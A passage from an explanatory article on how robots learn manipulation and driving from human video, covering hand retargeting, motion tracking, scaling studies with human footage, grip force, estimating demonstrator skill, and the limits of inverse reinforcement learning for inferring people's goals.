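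Nikulin and colleagues got better results when they used those labels while the codes were forming, but in most of their experiments the labels and the video came from the same simulated body. They also trained on video of three of the four bodies and used labels from the other, which is closer to learning from people and then controlling a robot. The labels again improved the codes, but the resulting policy did no better than one trained only on the labelled examples.

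## Carrying human movement over to robots

A robot that learns from videos of people differs from them in its body, including its arms and hands, and in its senses and controls. Roboticists call this difference the embodiment gap. Nikulin and colleagues faced the same difficulty when moving from one simulated body to another.

A person can turn a key between thumb and forefinger while the other three fingers hold the rest of the bunch out of the way. The most common robot hand, a gripper with two fingers that open and close, cannot do this. A robot's arms also have different proportions, so an elbow position that suits a person may make the robot's elbow hit a cupboard door. The training images show skin and sleeves, while the robot's camera shows the robot's metal parts. Human video also lacks the joint readings that a robot receives, so the model in *EgoScale*, NVIDIA's project on dexterous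 robot hands, uses a learned placeholder for them.

Apart from the latent actions already described, engineers have three main ways to carry human movement over to robots. They can reconstruct the person's hand in three dimensions and convert its movement into robot commands, follow points or objects through the image, or train a model to predict how the video will continue.

### Reconstructing the hand in three dimensions

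A head camera moves with its wearer. If someone steps forward 20 centimetres while holding a cup at a constant distance from their face, the cup stays still in the picture although the hand has moved through the room. The software in *EgoScale* therefore makes two estimates for each frame. One is the camera's pose in the room, $T^t$, which it works out from how the scene shifts between frames. The other is the wrist's pose relative to the camera, $H^t$. Each pose is a matrix that holds both a position and an orientation, and multiplying the two gives the wrist's pose in the room:

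$$W^t = T^t H^t.$$

The policy predicts a short run of actions at a time, and each action is the wrist's movement since the start of that run:

$$\Delta W^t = (W^0)^{-1} W^t.$$

Suppose the hand stays 40 centimetres in front of the camera during the step forward. It starts 40 centimetres from the camera's original position and ends 60 centimetres from it, so the formula gives a forward movement of 20 centimetres. The choice of origin doesn't affect this result, because measuring from another point multiplies both poses by the same matrix $G$, which cancels in $(GW^0)^{-1}\,GW^t = \Delta W^t$. A constant error in the camera's estimated position cancels in the same way, but an error that grows during the movement becomes part of the computed action.

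The robot accepts arm commands in the same form, as changes in the position and orientation of its wrist. Its controller works out the shoulder and elbow angles, so the robot doesn't need to copy the person's elbow movements.

Fingers need a separate conversion, called retargeting. *EgoScale* starts from 21 points on the human hand and searches for the angles of the 22 joints in a particular robot hand that best reproduce them. In its simplest form, the problem is

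$$\hat q_t = \arg\min_{q_{\min} \le q \le q_{\max}} \sum_j w_j \,\lVert f_j(q) - x_{t,j} \rVert^2,$$

where $x_{t,j}$ is the position of point $j$ on the human hand and $f_j(q)$ is where the matching point on the robot hand would be if its joints had the angles $q$. The weight $w_j$ sets how much each point counts, and the limits keep every joint within the robot's range. The project's program balances several goals of this kind, so that a pinch remains a pinch and a fist remains a fist. It begins each frame's search from the previous frame's answer and then smooths the angles to reduce jitter.

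The developers compared this method with two simpler ones on tasks such as sorting cards and picking up fruit with tongs. Policies that learned only wrist movement from the human video did badly on every task, often holding tools too loosely or closing the hand too early. Policies that learned fingertip positions did better on some tasks, but small errors in those positions often produced implausible joint angles. Policies that learned joint angles gave the most consistent results.

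A gripper needs a cruder conversion. *Ego4WAM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) places an imaginary gripper midway between the tips of the thumb and index finger and uses the distance between them as its opening. This works for a pinch but can mislead when somebody wraps a whole hand around a jar. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, considered the opening too hard to estimate while a hand is holding something, so they took only the hand's path from the human video. Their policy learned from robot data when to open and close the gripper.

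Copying positions can still produce a useless movement. If the reconstruction is off by half a centimetre, the robot's fingers may close on air or try to occupy the same space as the cup. One remedy is to treat the reconstructed motion as a target and let a simulated robot find its own way of achieving it through reinforcement learning, as the 2018 acrobatics project did with whole bodies. For handling objects, a simple reward is

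$$r_t = e^{-\alpha \lVert h_t - \hat h_t \rVert^2} + e^{-\beta \lVert b_t - \hat b_t \rVert^2},$$

where $h_t$ and $b_t$ are the positions of the simulated hand and the object, $\hat h_t$ and $\hat b_t$ are their positions in the reconstruction, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how strict the comparison is. A robot that copies the hand perfectly but drops the cup loses the second part of the reward. It can therefore learn to depart from the person's movement where its own body requires it.

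Feng and colleagues' HERMES project uses reinforcement learning to turn human motion, some of it from raw video, into physically plausible behaviour for mobile robots with dexterous hands. The drawback of training in simulation is that somebody has to build a simulated version of each object and guess its weight and friction.

### Following points and objects

Because a cupboard door swings the same way whoever pushes it, some methods record how things in the scene moved and leave the robot to reproduce that movement with its own body. Feng and colleagues describe several versions. ATM predicts where points in the image will move next and uses the predictions to guide the robot's policy. Other systems track the position and orientation of a whole object, or record where a hand made contact and which way it then moved. Masquerade edits videos of people to look like recordings of a robot, which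 also reduces the difference in appearance.

Points in a flat image have two weaknesses. They move whenever the camera does, and a point coming straight towards the lens hardly moves at all. Collins, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *FloMo*, therefore follow points in three dimensions. Ready-made software tracks 4,096 points through each clip of 16 frames, and the model learns to predict how far each point has moved since the first frame:

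$$F_i(u,v) = p_i(u,v) - p_0(u,v).$$

Here $p_i(u,v)$ is the position in frame $i$ of the point that started at pixel $(u,v)$. The software measures every position relative to where the camera was in the first frame, which removes the camera's movement. The researchers started from a model that already generated video and stored the three components of each displacement as the red, green and blue values of a picture, so the model could predict motion in a format close to the one it had learned.

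Collins and colleagues trained a model that predicts motion on about 82 hours of head-camera video without action labels and 14 hours of robot teleoperation. On three tasks involving objects or movements that only the human video had shown, such as pulling a string, the robot succeeded in 18 of 30 attempts. Without the human video in training, it succeeded in 1 of 15. A version that predicted video frames instead of motion succeeded in 2 of 30, and an earlier system that tracked points in the two-dimensional image succeeded in 6 of 30. The samples are small, but the difference between 18 and 2 successes is unlikely to be due to chance.

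The robot recordings were still essential, since they were the only data that connected a predicted motion to a command.

### Predicting the next frames

A model that predicts video needs no hand reconstruction or point tracking, so it can learn from footage on which those methods fail. Developers usually build video prediction into a world-action model, a policy that predicts future video and robot movements together. As in WALA, clips without action labels still contribute to training, in this case only through errors in the predicted frames.

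Sun and colleagues tested how much this helps on RoboDojo, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks. They trained the same model in several ways, then gave every version the same robot demonstrations of the test tasks.

| Earlier training | Do actions depend on the predicted frames? | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 3.15% |
| 12,000 hours of human video with action labels, plus about 90 hours of robot data | No | 6.42% |
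| 15,000 hours of human video without labels | No | 9.45% |
| The unlabelled stage, then the labelled one | No | 10.78% |
| 15,000 hours of human video without labels | Yes | 14.35% |

Unlabelled video tripled the success rate, from 3.15% to 9.45%. Letting the policy use the predicted frames to choose its actions added about another five percentage points. RoboDojo is hard for every current system, and the best overall score that Sun and colleagues list is 22.48%, for OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6-Astra. But on tasks that need precision, GPT-6-Astra succeeded only 4% of the time, compared with 22.25% for the best version of their own model.

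The unlabelled stage used more footage and nearly twice as many training steps, so its better results in the table don't show that action labels are worse than none. Also, 12,000 of its 15,000 hours came from clips whose hand tracking had passed the researchers' quality checks. Training ignored the labels, but software could track the hands in most of the footage, so raw online video might help less.

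Researchers disagree about whether predicting whole frames is worthwhile. Collins and colleagues argue that it wastes much of a model's capacity on texture and lighting, which don't affect what the robot should do. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in *EgoStudy*. As they added human video, a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and an instruction and outputs only movements, represented human and robot scenes more similarly. Their world-action model did not, perhaps because it had to encode what each kind of hand looks like. Even so, the world-action model usually predicted robot movements more accurately. Collins and colleagues also had less than a hundredth as much human video as Sun and colleagues, and frame prediction may need a lot of footage before it helps.

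### How EgoScale improved with more video

*EgoScale* provides the clearest evidence that more human video produces a better robot. Its developers trained the same model on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of labelled head-camera video. They then measured how well each version predicted people's wrist and finger movements in 2,000 recordings kept out of training. The lowest average squared error that each version reached followed

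$$L = 0.024 - 0.003 \ln D$$

almost exactly. The paper defines $D$ as the number of hours, but at 20,000 hours the formula would then give a negative error, which is impossible for a square. It makes sense if $D$ is in thousands of hours. The error then falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to about 0.015 at 20,000, and each doubling of the footage removes about 0.002.

This kind of fit is called log-linear because the error falls in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the hours. Each doubling of the footage lowers the error by the same amount. The line has to bend eventually, since it would reach zero error at about three million hours, less than a third of what Memories.ai hopes to have collected by March 2027.

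More human video also improved the robot's performance. After further training on robot demonstrations of each task, its average score for task completion was 0.30 with 1,000 hours of human video and 0.71 with 20,000. The score gives credit for partial progress, so it is not the share of attempts the robot finished. Most tasks came with 100 robot demonstrations, which the human video made more useful but did not replace.

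For their best policies, the developers added a training stage between the human video and the final task. They recorded people and a robot doing the same 344 kinds of tabletop task, which produced about 50 hours of human data and 4 hours of robot data. The people wore motion-capture gloves and wrist trackers, and the cameras matched the robot's in position and type. Unlike most of the 20,854 hours of human video used in the earlier stage, these recordings were deliberate demonstrations under laboratory conditions.

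After only one robot demonstration of folding a shirt and 100 matched human ones, the robot folded shirts successfully 88% of the time. It unscrewed bottle caps 55% of the time after one robot demonstration for each bottle. Models failed at both tasks if their training left out either the large collection of human video or the matched recordings. The matched recordings included some folding, so folding a shirt was a new task, but some of the movements were familiar.

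### What Physical Intelligence's robots learned from 14 hours

Kareer and colleagues, working with the company Physical Intelligence, used 14 hours of human recordings to teach particular new things to π0.5, a vision-language-action model already trained on data from many robots. In one test, the robot had to put spice bottles on a rack in a kitchen that appeared only in the human video. In another, the robot data showed eggs going into cartons, but only the human video showed someone sorting them by colour.

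| Task | What only the human video showed | Robot data alone | Robot data and human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spice rack | The kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | Some of the objects | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs | Sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

The first two rows give the share of attempts that succeeded, and the last two give the share of objects and eggs that went to the right place. Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) describes the overall gain as roughly twofold, which fits the first two tasks better than the others. The egg result is still more striking, because a robot that ignored colour would get about half the eggs right, and the model trained without human video did little better than that. The model trained with human video learned a rule for where the eggs should go as well as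 how to move.

The people in these recordings were demonstrating. Kareer and colleagues told them to repeat each task many times, in the style of robot teleoperation, and to keep their hands in view so that the software could track them. The researchers chose this setup to isolate the differences in appearance and movement between people and robots, and they leave recordings of daily life to future work. Their results therefore show that a robot can learn from people demonstrating tasks with their own bodies, but don't establish whether it can learn from people who aren't demonstrating.

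The benefit of adding human video also depended on what the model had already learned from robots. The researchers repeated the experiment with models trained on different shares of the available variety of robot tasks and scenes. Human video did not help models trained on none or a quarter of that variety, and on the dresser task it did not help even at half. It clearly helped at three-quarters, and it helped most when the earlier training also included other types of robot.

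The researchers suggest that varied robot training leads a model to represent similar situations alike, whatever body the image shows. In plots of the models' internal representations, human and robot images formed separate groups after little robot training and overlapped after more, which fits this explanation. The plots do not show that the overlap caused the better performance, since both could result from a generally stronger model.

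### Comparing the larger studies

Several projects in 2026 studied how the amount and type of human video affect a robot. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared human video directly with robot data. The same laboratory then built a much larger open collection, and *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used it to train models on up to 50,000 hours. *Open-HumanWAM* also briefly describes Dyna-2, a world-action model from Dyna Robotics that trained on a million hours.

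| Study | Human video | Action labels on it | Robot data | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanScale (Ma and colleagues) | 100 to 5,000 hours | Estimated from hand poses | 1,500 demonstrations after the human video; a rival model began with 5,000 hours of robot data | Prediction error on robot recordings; success on three real tasks |
| Ego4WAM (Sun and colleagues) | Up to 15,000 hours | None in the first stage; estimated hand movements for 12,000 hours in the second | About 90 hours in the second stage, then demonstrations of the test tasks | Success in simulation and on real robots |
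| EgoStudy (Yuan and colleagues) | About 19 to 1,853 hours | Hand poses from tracking or annotation | About 354 hours, mixed in throughout | Separate prediction errors for wrist and fingers; success in simulated kitchens |
| Open-HumanWAM (Ma and colleagues) | 100 to 50,000 hours | Hand poses from tracking or estimation | Demonstrations after the human video; a second model trained on both together | Success in simulation and on real robots |
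| Dyna-2 | Up to 1 million hours | Not described | Used after the human video | Prediction of robot actions; task performance after robot training |

The last column matters most when comparing the results. Prediction error measures how far a model's proposed movement is from a recorded one, with the model's inputs taken from the recording. In a closed-loop test, the policy's own actions determine its next input, so errors can compound, as they did for the simulated drivers.

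Prediction error and task success can improve by very different amounts. When Yuan and colleagues increased the human video a hundredfold and kept the robot data fixed, the error in predicted wrist position on recordings from a real robot fell by about a fifth. Success in simulated kitchens rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for their vision-language-action model and from 39.6% to 45.4% for their world-action model. With 240 attempts per model, those gains are 13 and 14 more successes. Either gain alone could easily be due to chance, although both models improved.

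The error for wrist rotation and fingertips did not consistently fall, which helps explain the modest gain in success. Reaching towards a bottle takes up most of the movement and therefore accounts for most of the average error, but whether the cap comes off depends on a few moments of finger contact.

In *EgoScale*, by contrast, prediction error was a good guide to the robot's task score. The models compared differed only in how much human video they had trained on, and the video had detailed finger labels. The same relationship may not hold between models with different designs or data.

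*Open-HumanWAM* avoids the problem by measuring success directly. It reports that success in simulation, under conditions absent from the robot demonstrations, rose linearly with the logarithm of the hours of human video. In tests of four tasks on a real robot, with the tablecloth and lighting changed, average success was 2.5% without human video and 67.5% with 50,000 hours of it. The gain was smaller for a model trained on both human and robot data and tested on 20 tasks for which it had received no specific training. Adding 45,900 hours of human video to 14,600 hours of robot data raised its average success on these tasks from 20.0% to 30.5%.

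On RoboDojo, the Open-HumanWAM model trained on 50,000 hours of human video succeeded 14.17% of the time, almost the same as the Ego4WAM model trained on 15,000 hours. The models differ in other ways, but having more than three times as much footage did not give Open-HumanWAM an advantage.

The variety of the footage matters too. Yuan and colleagues found that training on a single source of human video made the wrist error 2.8 to 5.7 times as large as training on a similar amount from several sources. But when Sun and colleagues expanded the footage from the 500 most common tasks to 6,000, the robot got better at long tasks and unfamiliar situations but worse at tasks that need precision. For the same number of hours, more footage of the common tasks often worked better than footage of a wider range.

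How researchers prepare the footage also affects how well models learn. Yuan and colleagues started with about 18,000 hours of raw video and kept roughly a tenth. Models did worse when the researchers left recordings whole instead of cutting them into complete actions, even with detailed descriptions attached. Footage of ordinary life has no markers showing where one task ends and the next begins, so a person or a program has to add them afterwards.

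### Where the studies disagree about robot data

The strongest claim for human video comes from *HumanScale*, which trained one model on 5,000 hours of human video and another on 5,000 hours of robot recordings, then trained both on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations. On tasks included in those demonstrations, the two models had similar prediction errors (0.0067 for human video and 0.0071 for robot data). On new tasks, the human-video model's error was about 20% lower (0.0204 versus 0.0254). Adding more human video kept reducing the error on new tasks, while adding more robot data made no consistent difference.

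The trials on a real robot compared the model pretrained on human video with one that had no pretraining, and did not include the model pretrained on robot data. Success was 92.5% against 40.0% with familiar objects, and 90.0% against 0.0% with new ones. These are impressive gains over no pretraining, but the paper's abstract makes the result sound stronger. It reports the gains of 52.5 and 90 percentage points in the same sentence as the equal amounts of data, which suggests that they were measured against the robot-trained model.

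The comparison of errors is relevant to anyone deciding which hours of data to buy, but it does not show that a robot learns more from a human movement than from a robot one. An hour of human video contains many more movements than an hour of teleoperation, because robots move slowly and operators pause. The 100-hour sets contained about 45,000 human movements and 8,000 robot ones. The researchers also chose the human footage for its variety. They kept the test tasks out of the robot data but did not describe a similar check on the human video.

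Kareer and colleagues compared human video with the robot's own data by how well the robot performed. On the egg and dresser tasks, human video worked nearly as well as a similar amount of the robot's own data. On clearing a table, the robot's own data worked better, and human video was about as useful as recordings from a different type of robot.

Kareer and colleagues found that human video helps only after varied robot training, which seems to conflict with *EgoScale* and *Open-HumanWAM*, where models learned from human video first and still benefited. The most likely explanation is the difference in scale. Fourteen hours of human video can teach a model about one kitchen if it already relates human hands to robot hands. With tens of thousands of hours, the video itself can provide the broad experience that Kareer and colleagues' model got from robots. To settle the question, researchers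 would have to train the same model on different amounts of human and robot data and test every combination on a robot.

None of the studies shows that a robot can do without robot data. In a cloth-folding test, Sun and colleagues combined 500 human demonstrations with varying numbers of robot demonstrations. With 100 robot demonstrations, the robot succeeded 80% of the time under familiar conditions. With 20, the human demonstrations could not make up for the missing robot data. After the model had also trained on thousands of hours of varied human video and about 90 hours of other robot data, 20 robot demonstrations were enough to reach 80%.

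What robots learn from human video is also uncertain. In *CamAct*, Gu, Qing and colleagues (2026) used 36 hours of online videos filmed by people walking around, with no demonstrations of handling objects. They estimated how the camera moved and trained a robot policy to predict that movement as well as robot actions. On four real tasks, such as opening a drawer, successes rose from 35 to 44 out of 64. Performance on simulated tasks also improved.

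The robot could not have learned how to open a drawer from the walking videos. Gu and colleagues point out that a walker's view changes much as the view from a camera on a robot's wrist does, so the policy may have learned how movement alters what a camera sees. Some of the benefit of videos of skilled hands in other studies may come from learning this too. The walking videos are the closest of these datasets to the original meaning of a demonstration in the wild, since the people in them were not showing anybody how to handle objects.

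### Force and touch

The firmness of a grip, one of the facts that an image can leave uncertain, depends on what the hand is holding. Suppose someone lifts a 300-gram cup between two fingertips. Friction has to support the cup's weight, so each finger must press with a force $N$ of at least

$$N \ge \frac{mg}{2\mu},$$

where $m$ is the cup's mass, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\mu$ measures how well the fingers grip the surface. With a dry cup and $\mu = 0.6$, each finger needs about 2.5 newtons. With a wet one and $\mu = 0.2$, it needs about 7.4. A rigid cup does not visibly bend under either force, so the two grips can look the same on camera.

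Retargeting can turn this missing information into a weak grip. Many robot hands, including the one in *EgoScale*, take target joint angles as commands. To a first approximation, each finger then behaves like a spring that pulls towards its target:

$$F = k\,(x_{\text{target}} - x_{\text{surface}}).$$

Here $k$ is the stiffness of the finger's control, and the two positions are measured along the direction of the squeeze. In the video, the person's fingertip rests on the cup's surface. If retargeting reproduces that position perfectly, the target and the surface coincide and the force is zero, so the robot touches the cup without holding it. In teleoperation, the operator commands the gripper to close further than the object allows, and the recorded command includes this extra closing. This is one reason a few hours of robot data can add information that thousands of hours of human video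 lack.

Touch also guides movements as they happen. When a cup starts to slip, a person feels it and tightens their grip, often before the cup has visibly moved. The video then shows only a hand holding a cup steady, so a policy trained on it gets no example of the slip or the correction, although it will need examples of both when its own grip fails.

Yuan and colleagues suspect that contact is part of the reason more human video did not improve their finger predictions. A small error in the estimated pose can change which part of a finger touches an object, and a robot hand may need to adjust differently from a human hand to keep hold of it.

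Some developers are adding touch to the recordings. *Open-HumanWAM* mentions Being-H0.8, a model that learns to predict touch as well as vision. But touch readings have to come from sensors on a hand, a glove or a robot, and existing online video doesn't include them.

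## What is assumed about the person's skill and purpose

Papers on learning from demonstration usually call the demonstrator "the expert". Behbahani and colleagues use the word for all the Purmerend drivers whose tracks they kept, and Zhang and Ohn-Bar describe the cars around their recording vehicle as "driven by expert drivers". The Purmerend footage contains no measure of how well anyone drove, and Zhang and Ohn-Bar tested their method in a simulator, where software controls the other cars.

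How much the label matters depends on what the policy is for. ViBe's simulated road users should behave like real ones, so they ought to include drivers who cut corners. Zhang and Ohn-Bar wanted a car that drives well, so every careless driver in the data would be a bad example labelled as good.

Other researchers want to know what the person was trying to achieve. Suppose someone carries a full cup slowly around a table. A robot that copies the movement learns to walk slowly around tables, but if it infers that the person didn't want to spill anything, it can go straight across the room when the table is gone and move faster when the cup is empty.

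Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that inferring a person's goal in order to copy them has a different standard of success from inferring it in order to act on their behalf. For copying, the inferred goal doesn't have to be the person's real one, as long as it leads to the right behaviour. But if a machine is going to act on the person's behalf, inferring the wrong goal is a failure even when that goal explains every action in the recording.

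### When people do different things

Copying runs into trouble even when everyone in the recordings is competent. Suppose a bollard stands in the middle of a cycle path. Half the cyclists pass it one metre to the left and half pass it one metre to the right. If a policy outputs a single position $a$, measured in metres from the bollard, its average squared error is

$$\tfrac12 (a+1)^2 + \tfrac12 (a-1)^2 = a^2 + 1.$$

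The error is smallest at $a = 0$, so the policy steers into the bollard, which none of the cyclists did. Giving the policy each cyclist's destination would help at a fork in the road, but not here, because the cyclists were all going the same way.

The remedy is a policy that can give separate probabilities to several options. A common choice is a mixture of bell curves,

$$\pi(a \mid o) = \sum_j \alpha_j\, \mathcal{N}(a;\, \mu_j, \sigma_j^2),$$

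where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the centre and width of curve $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is its share of the probability. With one curve centred on each side of the bollard, each about 10 centimetres wide, the policy has practically no chance of choosing the middle. FDM-1's bins for mouse movements and SMART's vocabulary of motions achieve the same thing by listing the possible actions separately.

A policy of this kind can still hit the bollard if it makes a new choice at every step, since it may start towards the left and then switch direction. *InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) has the policy choose only once per drive. It extends GAIL with a code $c$, which the program draws at random at the start of each drive and keeps until the end. The policy becomes $\pi(a \mid o, c)$, so different codes can produce different styles of driving.

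Ordinary GAIL gives the policy no reason to pay attention to the code. Li and colleagues therefore add a network, $Q$, that tries to guess the code from what the policy does. Leaving aside a term that encourages variety, the policy's reward at each step becomes

$$-\log D(o,a) + \lambda \log Q(c \mid o,a),$$

where $D$ is GAIL's discriminator and $\lambda$ sets the importance of the guess. If both codes led to the left of the bollard, $Q$ could do no better than chance. The policy earns more by assigning each code its own side.

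In a simple test, the demonstrations were three kinds of roughly circular path on a plane. Behaviour cloning drifted off the circles. GAIL produced circles but did not separate the three kinds, whereas InfoGAIL reproduced each kind under its own code. The researchers had set the number of codes to three and made them equally likely, but nobody knows how many kinds of behaviour there are among cyclists on a real street, or how common each kind is.

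The codes also separate driving styles without showing which are better. One code might come to represent drivers who leave large gaps and another drivers who are looking at their phones, so somebody has to watch the results to find out which to use. Li and colleagues note that a policy copied from poor demonstrators will itself be poor. In a racing simulator, they added a penalty for hitting other cars or leaving the road, and the policy drove much further on average. The penalty worked because it added knowledge about good driving that the researchers already had and didn't need to learn from the recordings.

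### Estimating how skilled each person is

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, try to work out who is skilled from the recordings themselves. Their method, ILEED, assumes that there is one best policy, $\pi^*$, and that weaker demonstrators follow it less reliably. When there is a fixed list of $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, person $i$ behaves according to

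$$\pi_i(a \mid o) = \rho_i(o)\, \pi^*(a \mid o) + \frac{1 - \rho_i(o)}{|\mathcal{A}|}.$$

The skill level $\rho_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and can depend on the situation, since someone may be good at washing dishes and bad at vacuuming. With four possible actions, one of which is clearly best, a person with a skill of 0.9 takes the best action 92.5% of the time, while a person with a skill of 0.2 takes it 40% of the time and otherwise picks at random among the other three.

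For continuous movements, ILEED divides the variance of the best policy's bell curve by $\rho_i$, so that weaker demonstrators scatter more widely. With a single curve, the log-probability of an action is

$$-\rho_i\, \frac{(a - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \tfrac12 \log \rho_i + \text{constant}.$$

Training therefore moves the policy towards each recorded action in proportion to the person's estimated skill. The middle term prevents the program from improving its score by assigning everyone a low skill level. Training adjusts the policy and the skill levels together, so people whose actions agree with the emerging policy gain more influence over it.

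The weakness of this approach is that it treats agreement as skill. If four out of five drivers roll through a stop sign, ILEED will tend to classify rolling through as the best policy and the driver who stops as erratic. Like Schur's method for recovering actions, ILEED also needs recordings grouped by person, so it can't be used on anonymous traffic tracks.

ILEED did very well when the demonstrators were simulated programs whose errors really were random. In a grid with obstacles, where nine of ten demonstrators acted almost entirely at random, it scored 0.91 out of 1, compared with 0.18 for behaviour cloning. It can also combine different demonstrators' strengths. When each of three simulated demonstrators had mastered a different task and did very badly at the others, ILEED scored 0.70, while the best demonstrator scored 0.44.

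The gains were smaller when the demonstrations came from people. Six operators of varying ability had each recorded 50 demonstrations of a robot arm placing a square nut on a rod.

| Recordings used | Success with behaviour cloning | Success with ILEED |
|---|---|---|
| Two worst operators | 39.3% | 46.7% |
| Two middling operators | 45.3% | 53.3% |
| Two best operators | 66.0% | 72.7% |
| All six | 78.0% | 78.0% |

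ILEED helped with each pair but made no difference with all six operators, where one would expect knowledge of their skill to matter most. In the same table, behaviour cloning did 12 percentage points better with everyone's recordings than with those of the two best operators alone, which is a reason for caution about discarding recordings. It had three times as many recordings to learn from, so the result doesn't mean that clumsy demonstrations are as useful as good ones, but adding them helped in this case.

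Beliaev and colleagues also tested ILEED on chess endgames from a website where people play for their own enjoyment. They sorted the players into five bands by rating and labelled each game with its band, but did not give ILEED the order of the bands. Its skill estimates still rose with rating, from 0.9207 for the weakest band to 0.9329 for the strongest, although the top two were almost tied. This is encouraging evidence from people who weren't demonstrating, but grouping the players by rating beforehand made the task easier than it would be with thousands of unrated individuals.

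The large robot projects of 2026 select their human video by criteria that don't measure whether the person was doing the job well. Sun and colleagues checked that software had tracked the hands properly, and Ma and colleagues chose footage for its variety.

### Inferring a goal from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function, $R$, from a person's behaviour. The function assigns a number to each step according to how much the person likes or dislikes it. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell gave two reasons for doing this when they set out the problem in 2000. Researchers could use it to model how people and animals learn, and engineers could give the inferred reward to a machine as its objective. A reward is often a much shorter description of a task than a policy. In driving, for example, "get there quickly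 without hitting anything" is much shorter than a description of how to steer in every situation.

GAIL also produces a reward, which is its discriminator's score. But *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that methods like GAIL, though good at imitation, do not generally identify the reward the person was pursuing.

To work back from actions to rewards, a program needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how people's choices depend on what they want. The simplest is that people always choose the best option, but then a single slip contradicts the model. The usual alternative is the noisy-choice model, also called Boltzmann rationality:

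$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q(s,a)}.$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the person can expect from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then acting as well as possible. The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably they choose actions with higher $Q$. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and when $\beta$ is large they almost always choose the best action.

Suppose someone picks the better of two options 73% of the time. If the options differ in value by $\Delta$, the model gives

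$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}} = 0.73, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta\Delta = \ln\frac{0.73}{0.27} \approx 1.$$

The recording determines only the product of $\beta$, which measures how reliably the person chooses the better option, and the difference in value between the options. If that product is 1, the difference in value is 1 when $\beta = 1$ and 0.5 when $\beta = 2$. The same choices could therefore come from a careless person with a strong preference or a careful person with a weaker one.

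This ambiguity is often harmless. Skalse and Abate proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that a program with the wrong $\beta$ still ranks all possible policies correctly, provided that the rest of the model is right and $\beta$ is the same in every situation. Halving every difference in value doesn't change which option is better. The ranking can be wrong when people are more careful in some situations than in others. Suppose a cyclist takes the safer of two gaps in traffic 73% of the time while concentrating, and the quicker of two queues in a shop 73% of the time while distracted. If $\beta$ is 2 in traffic and 1 in the shop, the choice of queue matters twice as much to the cyclist as the choice of gap. A program that uses one $\beta$ for both will infer that they matter equally.

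### Goals and mistakes

The noisy-choice model can account for random mistakes, but many human mistakes are systematic. If most drivers follow the car in front too closely because they misjudge stopping distances, a system using the model will infer that they like being close to other cars.

It would be better to learn from the recordings both what people want and how they go wrong, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot determine both. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and limitations. Even an observer who knows the person's policy $\pi$ perfectly cannot determine $R$ from it, because for every reward there is some planner such that $p(R) = \pi$.

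For the drivers who follow too closely, all of these explanations fit:

- They want to keep a safe distance and misjudge it.
- They want exactly what they do, and do it perfectly.
- They want nothing at all and are following a fixed routine.
- They want the opposite of what they do, and get it wrong every time.

Watching the person on other roads won't help, because each explanation can be extended to cover whatever they do there. Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and reward. Any such program can be extended slightly to produce the person's behaviour, by applying the planner to the reward. A few more lines turn that behaviour into an explanation such as "they want exactly what they do" or "they want nothing". These absurd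 explanations are therefore always about as simple as the simplest one available. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds little more than two minus signs, so we can't use simplicity even to distinguish a person's goals from their opposites.

The sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to include the details of people's biases. In one experiment, people's bids for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate account of what those people wanted has to include how much of each bid was a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that the sensible explanation is longer, and they call this a conjecture. The proof also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any chosen explanation short.

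The result is less of an obstacle to copying, which needs only the policy. It is a serious problem for a machine that tries to give people what they want. If every reward remains possible, then whatever the machine does, there is some reward under which its loss is at least half the maximum possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the program needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, and that it can't learn these by watching. People seem to share some of them, since they often agree about when somebody else is being foolish. In their 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate proved that a fairly weak assumption is enough for the noisy-choice model to lead to a reward with the right best actions. The assumption is that people take every action at least occasionally and take the best one most often. This rules out the driver who always wants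 the opposite, but it doesn't help with the drivers who follow too closely, because their most common action is the mistake.

### When the model is slightly wrong

No model of human choice will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. In 2022, Skalse and Abate presumed that it would for errors in the assumed discount rate $\gamma$, which sets how much less people care about later rewards. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that a small error in $\gamma$ does not guarantee a small error in the inferred reward.

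The reason is that some changes to a reward have no effect on behaviour. Give every situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, and add

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$. This works like a deposit that a person pays on leaving a situation and gets back on arriving at the next one. Over a whole journey the payments cancel, except for a fixed amount at the start. The person's behaviour therefore contains no information about $\Phi$, and the program may include any version of it in its answer.

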